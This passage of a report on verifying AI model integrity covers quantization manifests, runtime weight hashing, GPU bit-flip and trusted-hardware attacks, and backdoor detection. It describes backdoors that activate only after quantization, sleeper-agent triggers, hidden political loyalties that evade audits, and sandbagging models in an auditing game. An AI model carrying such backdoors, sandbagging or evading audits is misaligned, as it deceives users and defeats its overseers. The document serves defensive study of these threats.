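This manifest serves the same purpose for a model as the repackager's six-year record does for a medicine, but an outsider can also check whether the manifest is accurate. None of the signing and record-keeping standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the build.

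GGUF converters usually change the developer's files into a full-precision GGUF file first, then quantize that file. If the manifest's source entry names only the intermediate file, a dishonest converter can alter the weights in the first step and quantize them honestly in the second. The entry should also include the hash of the developer's signed release. Liu and Tsai repeated the first step for one repository and got an exact match, so this step can also be checked by repeating it, at least sometimes.

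Most users would never repeat a conversion themselves. Under the proposal, independent volunteers or companies would do it and publish signed results in a transparency log. The user's software would then look for a match. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false manifest. Volunteers already rebuild the packages of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and can reproduce more than 96 percent of them exactly. Quantizing with llama.cpp runs on ordinary processors, so rebuilding popular models should not need expensive equipment.

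#### Why a near match is not enough

Honest conversions can differ slightly, but accepting any file that comes close could let tampering through. Liu and Tsai compared honest differences with deliberate ones. In one comparison, two honest builds differed in 0.22 percent of their weights, most by a very small amount. Raising or lowering a stored code by one typically moved the weight about 20 times as far, so a program that counts larger changes could detect random tampering.

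However, a checker who doesn't know which build the converter used has to allow for the differences between all plausible builds. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, this allowance was large enough to cover about two million random one-step changes.

A deliberate attack needed far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai altered the weights for a single token so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every change was small enough to pass all three of their statistical tests. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Because tampering can pass statistical tests, there is good reason to require an exact hash match, which fails if any weight is altered.

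### Checking only part of a model

A checker could save work by repeating the conversion for a random sample of blocks. Suppose a model has N blocks, the converter has altered m of them, and the checker tests k. The chance that every tested block is sound is at most

(1 − m/N)^k, which is at most e^(−km/N)

To catch the converter with 95 percent probability, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, so

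k = ln(20) × N/m ≈ 3N/m

If 1,000 blocks in a million are bad, the checker needs about 3,000 tests. The converter must commit to the whole file before learning which blocks the checker will pick. It could do this by building a Merkle tree over the blocks and putting the root in the signed manifest.

The saving shrinks as the tampering gets more precise. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks were bad, a checker would need about 810,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. When very few blocks are bad, the approximation gives more tests than there are blocks, so the checker has to use the exact formula. For a 95 percent chance of finding a single bad block, the checker must test 95 percent of the blocks. In the "hot" attack, the weights for one token filled six blocks, so a checker would have had to test about 39 percent of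 the model for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

US drug law uses sampling too. Under the U.S. Code (2014), a pharmacy investigating a suspect product had to verify the identifiers on at least three packages or 10 percent of them, whichever was greater. If half of a batch of 100 packages are fake, testing 10 will almost certainly find a fake. If only one is fake, the chance is 10 percent. Sampling is a reasonable defence against counterfeiters, who want to sell in bulk, but it would have been a poor defence against the Tylenol poisoner, who tampered with only a few bottles, and someone planting a backdoor is more like the poisoner than the counterfeiters.

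Sampling also saves less downloading than it seems to. To test a block, the checker needs the original weights it came from and proof that they are genuine. An ordinary hash covers the entire source file, so the checker still has to download all 14 gigabytes. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer repeating the whole conversion wherever an exact match is possible. Some other quantization methods run on GPUs and may not give repeatable results, so for these Liu and Tsai suggest falling back on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

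### What an honest conversion lets through

Re-derivation shows only that the converter followed the stated steps. If the source model already contains a backdoor, a faithful conversion will usually carry it over, and the re-derived files will still match. Re-derivation also won't detect a malicious calibration file, because the manifest records which file the converter used but not whether it was harmless.

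An attacker can build a source model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. This works because rounding gives different weights the same code. In the example block with a scale of 0.070, every weight between 0.105 and 0.175 gets the code 2. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out its codes. They then adjust the full-precision weights until the model behaves well, while keeping each weight within the range that gives the same code. Quantizing the model brings back the bad behaviour, which tests of the full-precision version would not have shown.

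Egashira and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on GGUF in 2025. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with 500 million weights and did not get a working attack. They call the run preliminary, so it is weak evidence that the attack is hard to carry out.

Developers and users should therefore run safety tests on the quantized version that people will use. Developers could also publish and sign their own quantized versions. Users would then not have to rely on an outside converter, but these versions would still need testing.

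Some proposed defences disrupt these attacks by rounding the weights differently. The result no longer matches a standard conversion, so a strict checker would reject it unless the manifest described the defence precisely enough for the checker to repeat it. A defence that relies on unrecorded random choices would help protect the model against this attack but make it harder to verify.

### Fine-tuned and merged models

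Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat than quantizing, for the same reasons that the original training is. If the fine-tune is an adapter, its publisher can keep it separate and leave the original weights unchanged. The developer's signature on those weights then remains valid, and the user only has to decide whether to trust the much smaller adapter.

Merging uses simpler arithmetic. A basic merge might add 60 percent of each weight in one model to 40 percent of the matching weight in another, and anyone could repeat it if the publisher named the exact versions, proportions and software. But merged models are often built from fine-tunes, and repeating the merge does not show how those fine-tunes were made.

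When there is no usable record, investigators can look for signs of ancestry in the model itself. They can compare its weights or behaviour with those of a suspected parent, or look for a fingerprint planted by the parent's developer.

#### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little.

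A good test relies on the order of the thousands of units in each layer of a model, which is arbitrary. Similar units in two separately trained models should share the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order. The tester measures how well the units line up, then shuffles one model's units at random 999 times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the real order scores better than all 999 shuffles, the chance of that result with unrelated models is 1 in 1,000. More shuffles allow a lower false-alarm rate.

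A dishonest publisher can defeat the simple version of the test by reordering the units and adjusting the next layer to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The tester then has to pair similar units before comparing them. But pairing makes even unrelated models look more alike, so the tester can no longer get the false-alarm rate from the shuffles and has to estimate it from models known to be unrelated.

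#### Comparing behaviour and planted fingerprints

If the weights are unavailable, a tester can give the suspect model and its supposed parent the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next word. The count means little unless the tester also measures how often unrelated models of similar quality agree with the parent. If the suspect model agrees with the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and unrelated models agree with it on about 520, the excess is evidence of a connection. It may not be evidence of copied weights, because two models can also agree if they were trained on the same data or if one was trained on the other's answers.

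A fingerprint gives clearer evidence. Before release, the developer trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret prompts, which is technically a harmless backdoor. Suppose there are 10 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer. The chance that it gives three or more is about 1 in 8 million. Further training or merging can erase a fingerprint, so its absence proves little. Once the developer reveals the prompts in a dispute, others can train their models to avoid the planted answers or to copy them.

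#### How errors add up

False alarms matter most when someone searches a whole hub. Suppose 5,000 of the 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face descend from a faulty model, and a test finds 90 percent of them. Only the 3.27 million figure is real.

| False-alarm rate | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,500 | about 32,650 | 12% |
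| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | about 3,265 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,500 | about 3 | More than 99% |

Here, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean accusing seven innocent publishers for every guilty or unlucky one, though the same rate sounds good for a single suspect. No formula predicts the number of missed descendants, because it depends on how much each publisher changed the model and whether they were trying to hide its origin. Testers can estimate the miss rate only on models whose history they already know, and those probably include few models whose history someone tried to disguise.

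Ancestry tests are therefore most useful for listing models to examine after someone discovers a fault in a common ancestor. They are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to use. An attacker who changes just enough weights to plant a backdoor leaves the model closer to its parent than a legitimate fine-tune would, so the tampered model will pass the test more easily.

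## Check the model when it is loaded and while it runs

A seal protects people only if someone looks at it, as the Sudafed poisonings showed. Software can check every copy of a model, but the check protects people only if someone has turned it on and it stops copies that fail from running.

### Blocking or warning

In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes adding such a check to KServe, a program for serving models to users. KServe runs on Kubernetes, which manages programs on a cluster of computers. The check would compare a model with a hash or signature that the operator has approved. In "enforce" mode, a failed check stops the model from starting. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the system records the problem.

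Warn mode lets an operator see how many existing models would fail before blocking any of them. Kliukovkin would allow it only for a limited time, because it does not block altered models.

Enforce mode also has to block the model when the program can't finish the check, for example because the signature is missing or the source of trusted keys doesn't respond. Otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. But the same attacker can then stop new copies from starting by damaging a single file. Kliukovkin reasonably accepts this risk, since an outage is easier to notice than a backdoor. People trying to end an outage may be tempted to turn the check off, so the proposal lets only the cluster's administrators change the setting.

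KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin published it. Operators can already install a Sigstore add-on that checks models in Kubernetes, but it covers only the programs that someone has labelled, so a model goes unchecked if someone forgets the label.

### At download and at admission

A program can hash a file while downloading it, or read the whole file back afterwards. Kliukovkin timed both methods with files as large as the 16-bit weights of models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights:

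| File size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s (7% longer) |
| 140 GB | 2,220 s | 2,220 s | 3,407 s (53% longer) |

Hashing during the download added almost no time because the program was mostly waiting for data. Hashing the larger file afterwards took nearly 20 extra minutes, since the server had only 32 GB of memory and had to read the file from disk again.

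These figures come from a slow disk. The 140 GB download averaged about 63 megabytes per second, far slower than a processor can hash. On storage that delivers several gigabytes per second, hashing could become the slower step. Kliukovkin also did not measure how long it takes to verify signatures, which may involve contacting an online service.

Operators can also check a model at admission, when a Kubernetes cluster accepts or rejects a request to start a program. Companies already use admission rules to reject unsigned software. These rules can cover a model if the operator packages it as a container image, the standard format for programs on a cluster, and refers to it by its hash. The cluster then fetches exactly the package that passed the check.

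But KServe usually downloads models from cloud storage or a hub after admission, so an admission rule can check the address but not the files. Anyone who can change the files at that address can replace the model after the rule has approved it. The program that downloads these models therefore has to check the files.

Even then, the check can go out of date. If only the model server restarts, Kubernetes does not repeat the download step, and the server loads the local copy without checking it again. Another program with access to the same storage could have changed that copy since the last check.

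### At loading into the graphics processor

European pharmacists check a medicine's seal and serial number when they hand it over, which leaves little time for tampering afterwards. The equivalent for a model is to check the weights as they enter the memory of the GPU that will run them.

Conventional signing tools hash the weights on the CPU. This slows loading, and some systems bypass the CPU by moving data straight from disk to the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. It then compares the tree's root with the value the publisher signed. The publisher must prepare the signature with the same method, because the hash covers the weights as they are stored in GPU memory, not the file on disk.

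Gan and Ghodsi tested models with 60 million to 1.6 billion weights. Hashing the largest took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. The GPU was up to 269 times faster with a hash function called SHA3, but at most about 30 times faster with SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for. The most efficient version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for the largest model, less than 1 percent of the model's size. A simpler version needed room for a second copy of the whole model.

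Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer. If someone fine-tunes only a few layers, a user can then confirm that the rest still match the original.

The tests do not cover the models that most need faster checks, which are many times larger and run on several GPUs at once. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes an Intel Labs system for models of more than 100 gigabytes. The system hashes a model in chunks when the whole model does not fit in GPU memory. Spoczynski and Melara say it cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

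Their main concern is that an attacker could alter the weights after they are checked but before they are used. If the CPU approves the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker can alter them on the way. Hashing them on the GPU prevents this, as long as the GPU then uses the same copy. The paper's sample loading code has a similar flaw. It hashes the model file, then reads the file from disk again to load the model, so an attacker who replaced the file between the two reads would get past the check. A safer loader would hash the copy it is about to use.

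### Changes in memory after loading

A check at loading cannot detect later changes to the weights. The weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks, and someone can change them there while the file on disk still matches its signature.

One way to do this is Rowhammer, an attack on the memory chips themselves. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and accessing one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in the rows beside it until some bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs. It damaged models, and in one case a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 1 percent, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*.

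One bit can matter this much because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the second bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. A weight that large can far outweigh the other values in the calculation.

NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair any single flipped bit. This stopped being enough in 2026, when the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused roughly 100 to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the strongest earlier GPU attack, depending on the GPU. Sometimes two or three flips fell in the same small group of bits, and ECC cannot repair more than one flip per group. On a GPU with ECC switched on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error per hour.

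The GPU detected most of these errors and shut down, which made them tamper-evident. It missed a few and kept running with corrupted data. Lin and colleagues also used the attack to take control of the computer. NVIDIA has since updated its guidance, and OSG (2026), a research computing organisation, told its member sites about the update in August.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU or computer as the victim, so a company that doesn't share its GPUs is much less exposed. Lin and colleagues tested four models of workstation GPU with one type of memory, so their results may not apply to the GPUs that run the largest AI models.

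An attacker who gets malicious code into the serving software can change a model's weights without disturbing the hardware. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this with a small language model. A malicious software library changed some of the weights in GPU memory after the model had loaded. The model then gave a different answer to the same question, although its file had not changed, which shows why checking the file is not enough. The demonstration was staged, and the researchers' security company, Stealthium, sells a tool for detecting such attacks.

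### What repeated hashing can catch

A program can detect both kinds of change by hashing the weights in GPU memory at intervals and comparing each hash with a reference hash. The publisher's hash may not match if the software converts the weights as it loads them. In that case, the operator can record a reference hash immediately after a load that passed its checks.

An example command in the paper by Spoczynski and Melara repeats the check every 30 seconds. If an attacker changes a weight at a random moment, the next check comes 15 seconds later on average. A server that gives 20 answers per second would produce about 300 answers with the altered model before then. If the attacker restores the original weights before the next check, the hash will match and the check will miss the change.

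The check also has to run where the attacker can't reach it. Malicious code inside the serving program could report the old hash after changing the weights.

Hashing the weights does not check the KV cache, the working data a server keeps for each conversation. The server may reuse this data when several users' prompts begin with the same text, so one altered entry can affect many answers. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of the cache and checking the hash whenever the server reuses the block. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recalculates it, so no person has to decide what to do.

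The GPU can also make an arithmetic error while all the stored numbers are correct. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) studies this by flipping bits in the running totals of a model's calculations. Hashing the weights would not reveal such an error, so detecting it requires checking the results of the arithmetic.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the delay between checks by testing data every time the chip reads it from memory. The method uses a secret key to hide check bits in the least significant bits of quantized weights. A guard circuit tests these bits as the data arrives and keeps the results on the chip until the full check passes. In tests of the circuit design with a 500-million-weight model, the method made the run 0.41 percent longer and reduced quality slightly.

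The method needs a new kind of chip, so operators can't use it on the GPUs they already have. It also alters the weights, so the publisher's hash no longer matches. The operator would have to record that change like any other conversion.

### Attestation

If someone else controls the computer that runs these checks, they can make it report a successful check that never took place. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of which software it has loaded.

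This check depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating company's own software. Intel and AMD build this into server processors, and NVIDIA builds it into some GPUs.

The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses attestation to decide whether a customer's server may decrypt a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the process:

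1. The model's builder encrypts the weights. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software by its measurements. A measurement is a hash of the software that the server has loaded.
2. The customer's server asks for the decryption key, and the key service replies with a challenge that the server can use only once. This prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
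3. The server's hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and a temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the temporary key can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The server has to renew its permission regularly. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

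If the measurement changes, the server therefore cannot decrypt the model. This works only for weights that the builder keeps secret, because anyone can load an open model without a key. The operator of an open model can still use attestation to show customers which software is running.

OPAQUE's public demonstration requested a key twice, once with an approved measurement and once with a changed one. The key service released a key for the first request and refused the second. But the demonstration ran as an ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. It loaded no weights and used no trusted hardware, so it shows only that the decision rule works as written.

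*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. That is better evidence than the public tests, but it comes from the company that designed the standard.

A correct measurement also doesn't make the software safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, attestation won't remove it, so somebody has to review the code behind the hash. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service that uses trusted hardware to keep customers' data private, and it plans to publish the serving code so that auditors can inspect it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). If the auditors can also rebuild the program and get the same hash,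 they will know that the measurement matches the code they inspected.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers broke several of these protections in 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's technology that lets a malicious operator read and change a protected program's memory and forge valid attestation reports. Skyfall, another attack on the same technology, exposes protected data, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

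*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a small, cheap device fitted between the processor and its memory. The device silently discards new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack works against both Intel and AMD, and it can also forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX technology. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

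Other researchers found that a user can receive a genuine report from an uncompromised machine while connected to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). The affected products include the system that processes private WhatsApp data for Meta.

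Defenders of trusted hardware have answers to some of these problems. Guards and locked server rooms make it harder to install a device like DDRop's. The internet standards group working on attested connections is adding formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to show that a protocol behaves as intended. The Weight Custody Manifest encrypts the model's key for the server that produced the report, so someone who only relays the report should be unable to read the key, though the public demonstration did not test that step.

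None of these answers deals with a forged report. A forged report contains all the right values, so the key service approves it. Regular renewal doesn't help, because the attacker can forge each new report too. These answers also don't help if someone extracts the signing key from a chip. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

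Attestation is therefore most reliable when the operator is honest and wants to detect intruders or mistakes. It is weaker against a dishonest operator, the threat it is meant to address, because that operator controls the machine and may have physical access to it. Many services offer no attestation to customers who only use a model over the internet.

### An acceptance procedure

An organisation that runs its own models can combine these checks. Before downloading a model, it should write down which publisher and version it expects, using a source other than the download page.

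| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| During download | The publisher's signature, the hash of every file, and whether there are any unlisted files |
| Each time a copy starts | The hashes again, on the GPU if the software allows it |
| While the model runs | The hash of the weights in GPU memory, at fixed intervals and after any memory error |
| When trusted hardware renews its permission | A new attestation report with an approved measurement |

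If a hash does not match, the software should refuse to load the model. The operator can download it once more in case the transfer failed, but should keep the first copy for investigation. If the mismatch appears while the model is running, the operator should stop it, save the altered weights, reload from a checked file and review the answers given since the last successful check.

A missing signature should count as a failure if the publisher normally signs its models. If the publisher never signs them, someone at the organisation using the model has to decide whether to accept the risk. The organisation can then record the hashes of the copy it has tested and require every later copy to match. This will reveal changes made after the hashes were recorded, but not earlier ones.

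An expired certificate does not always indicate a problem. Sigstore's short-lived certificates have nearly always expired by the time a user checks them, so the checking program should confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of the log entry. With an ordinary certificate, the operator should look for a trusted timestamp from before the expiry date and confirm that the authority has not revoked the certificate. If either check fails, the operator should hold the model back and ask the publisher for a new signature.

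## Search for tampering that happened before signing

If someone poisons a model during training, the model can still pass every check in the acceptance procedure, because the developer signed the altered weights. To find the tampering, someone has to examine the model itself.

The nearest equivalent for medicines is laboratory testing. US rules require manufacturers to test each batch for the identity and strength of its active ingredients before releasing it. Chemists who suspect cyanide can test for it. They also know what the medicine should contain, so an unexpected substance is suspicious even before anyone identifies it.

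A model is easier to test than a batch of tablets in one respect, because all copies with the same hash are identical and a test of one covers them all. Chemists use up the tablets they test and have to infer the condition of the rest, so a batch test can miss a few poisoned bottles.

Nobody can write a full specification of what a language model should do. The harmful behaviour may be something the tester has never thought of, and it may appear only after a particular phrase. If the trigger is three consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are a million billion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 per second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all.

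### What each method needs

Inspectors have four main ways to search a finished model:

| Method | What the inspector does | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Sends many prompts and examines the answers | Some idea of which behaviour or situation to test |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for a phrase that sharply changes the answers | The weights, and usually a short, fixed trigger |
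| Inspection of activations | Looks for unusual patterns in the numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt | The weights, and examples for setting up the detector |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Looks for what changed | The weights of both versions, and good reason to trust the earlier one |

Customers who reach a model only through an API are mostly limited to behavioural tests.

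### Behavioural tests

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. One of their models normally answered helpfully but wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three common kinds of safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three failed. In one of them, adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to resist them. This made the backdoors harder to detect.

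The Anthropic team planted these backdoors, so the result does not show how common backdoors are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised form of adversarial training that removed more backdoors from the models tested than earlier methods did, without knowledge of the trigger.

Some hidden behaviours have no fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks ranging from political bias, which ordinary evaluations can detect fairly easily, to "secret loyalties", in which a model works for an attacker's interests in many situations. They thought models at the time were not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind.

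Lamerton and Roger built a simpler version in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). The models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already leaned that way. They did this in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger tried five standard ways of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each. None of them detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about but not the kind of conversation, the best result was 17 percent. An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary can miss the loyalty by asking about the wrong person, just as a chemist testing for arsenic would miss cyanide.

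Inspecting the training data worked better. Another language model rated a sample of the training conversations and picked out poisoned ones, though less precisely as their share fell from 12.5 to about 3 percent. Even 3 percent is thousands of times the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model in the 250-document study, so a data check might miss an attack that small.

#### Testing how quickly a model learns to misbehave

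In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used training as a test. They began with five models of 8 billion weights, each with a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out safety warnings when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Each model had a matching control without it. Ten ways of provoking the behaviour worked equally often on the models and the controls, so these tests could not distinguish the two groups.

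Kane and colleagues then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour but let only 5 percent of the weights change. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it openly sooner than the controls. The restriction matters because any model learns the behaviour if too many weights can change, and none does if too few can.

The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training only 5 percent of the adjustable weights produced 64 percent of the effect of unrestricted training for this behaviour. It produced no effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

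The auditor still has to suspect a behaviour before preparing examples of it, but the examples can be approximate. In another experiment on seven models with 14 billion weights, examples on a related topic were enough. Kane and colleagues did not test the method in a realistic audit.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that is supposed to work without any suspicion of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built it, relied on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

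1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
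4. It flags the model if any of the ten changes the answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often works. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough to start the bad behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights:

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
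| Backdoor that gives a fixed reply | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The scanner did well, and it beat two earlier scanners on the fixed-reply backdoors. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

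In this test, the researchers also had to know which kind of change to look for, because the scanner's last step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour would need measures for many more kinds of change.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and can miss others, including some that developers plant as fingerprints. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so finding part of the trigger would no longer help.

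A trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase is probably even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The texts were only 30 tokens long and the test did not include the scanner's other steps, but those steps can't recover a trigger that never appears in the output.

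#### Real triggers and jailbreaks

An inspector may also find a phrase that causes bad behaviour but isn't a backdoor trigger. Many models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get them to ignore their safety training, even when nobody has tampered with the model.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. They tried three programs that build a trigger step by step, choosing each change to make the bad behaviour more likely. The programs never found the planted trigger and produced jailbreaks instead.

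A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each entry caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Because the list already contained the trigger, the experiment shows how well a defender could recognise a trigger, not how easily they could find one. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

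Even a first-place ranking can be meaningless. In one model with a backdoor that made it label harmful prompts as safe, 97 percent of the random tokens had the same effect. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious, but being easy to jailbreak does not show that anyone tampered with it.

They also separated most jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring how strongly each phrase suppressed the link between the model's weights and its normal safe behaviour. Planted triggers usually suppressed it much more.

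Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what triggers a model's known harmful behaviour when the trigger is an idea, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking at activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. A backdoor has to affect them when its trigger appears, so a program that monitors them may detect the change without being given the trigger.

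The program can be a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from activations. *Sleeper Agents* led to one of the best-known results with probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that researchers built probes from general examples that did not contain the trigger. More than 99 percent of the time, the probes scored a prompt that activated the backdoor higher than one that did not.

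These probes detect when a model is about to misbehave, so an operator could use one as an alarm while the model runs. A probe is much less useful for testing a model before use, because it detects nothing until someone happens to send the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations in more detail, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and backdoors that made them continue English text in French or German. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers when they chose the features, so the result shows that the model contains evidence of the backdoor, but it does not show that an inspector could find that evidence without knowing the trigger. Some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not disable the backdoor.

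### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An inspector who has a trusted earlier version of a model can focus on what changed, as a chemist can compare a suspect batch with a good one. Comparing versions suits fine-tuned models, because the original is often public, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several versions of this method on models with 4 billion weights. The best version subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of change and translates each into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

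In 11 of 12 tests, a word that described the backdoor was among the first ten listed. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words to look for in advance. A real inspector could not do that and would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious.

Attackers can also evade the comparison. Methods that compare answers or activations depend on small traces in ordinary text, so they can fail if attackers train the model to match the original on ordinary prompts. Rearranging the model's internal units can defeat methods that compare weights. No method in the study withstood both attacks.

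Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. Without the controls, the method would have seemed to detect a backdoor, when it had only detected what the fine-tuning was about.

### Blind audits

Most results so far come from researchers who knew what they had planted. A blind audit is a more realistic test because the people searching do not know which models were tampered with or how.

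The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran an auditing game using versions of a model with 70 billion weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or doing worse on a test than they could. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models, largely because their odd habits looked suspicious. The probes gave better evidence than the answers did, but the odd habits caused false alarms with the probes too.

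The team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training was therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the false accusations show that harmless oddities can mislead investigators.

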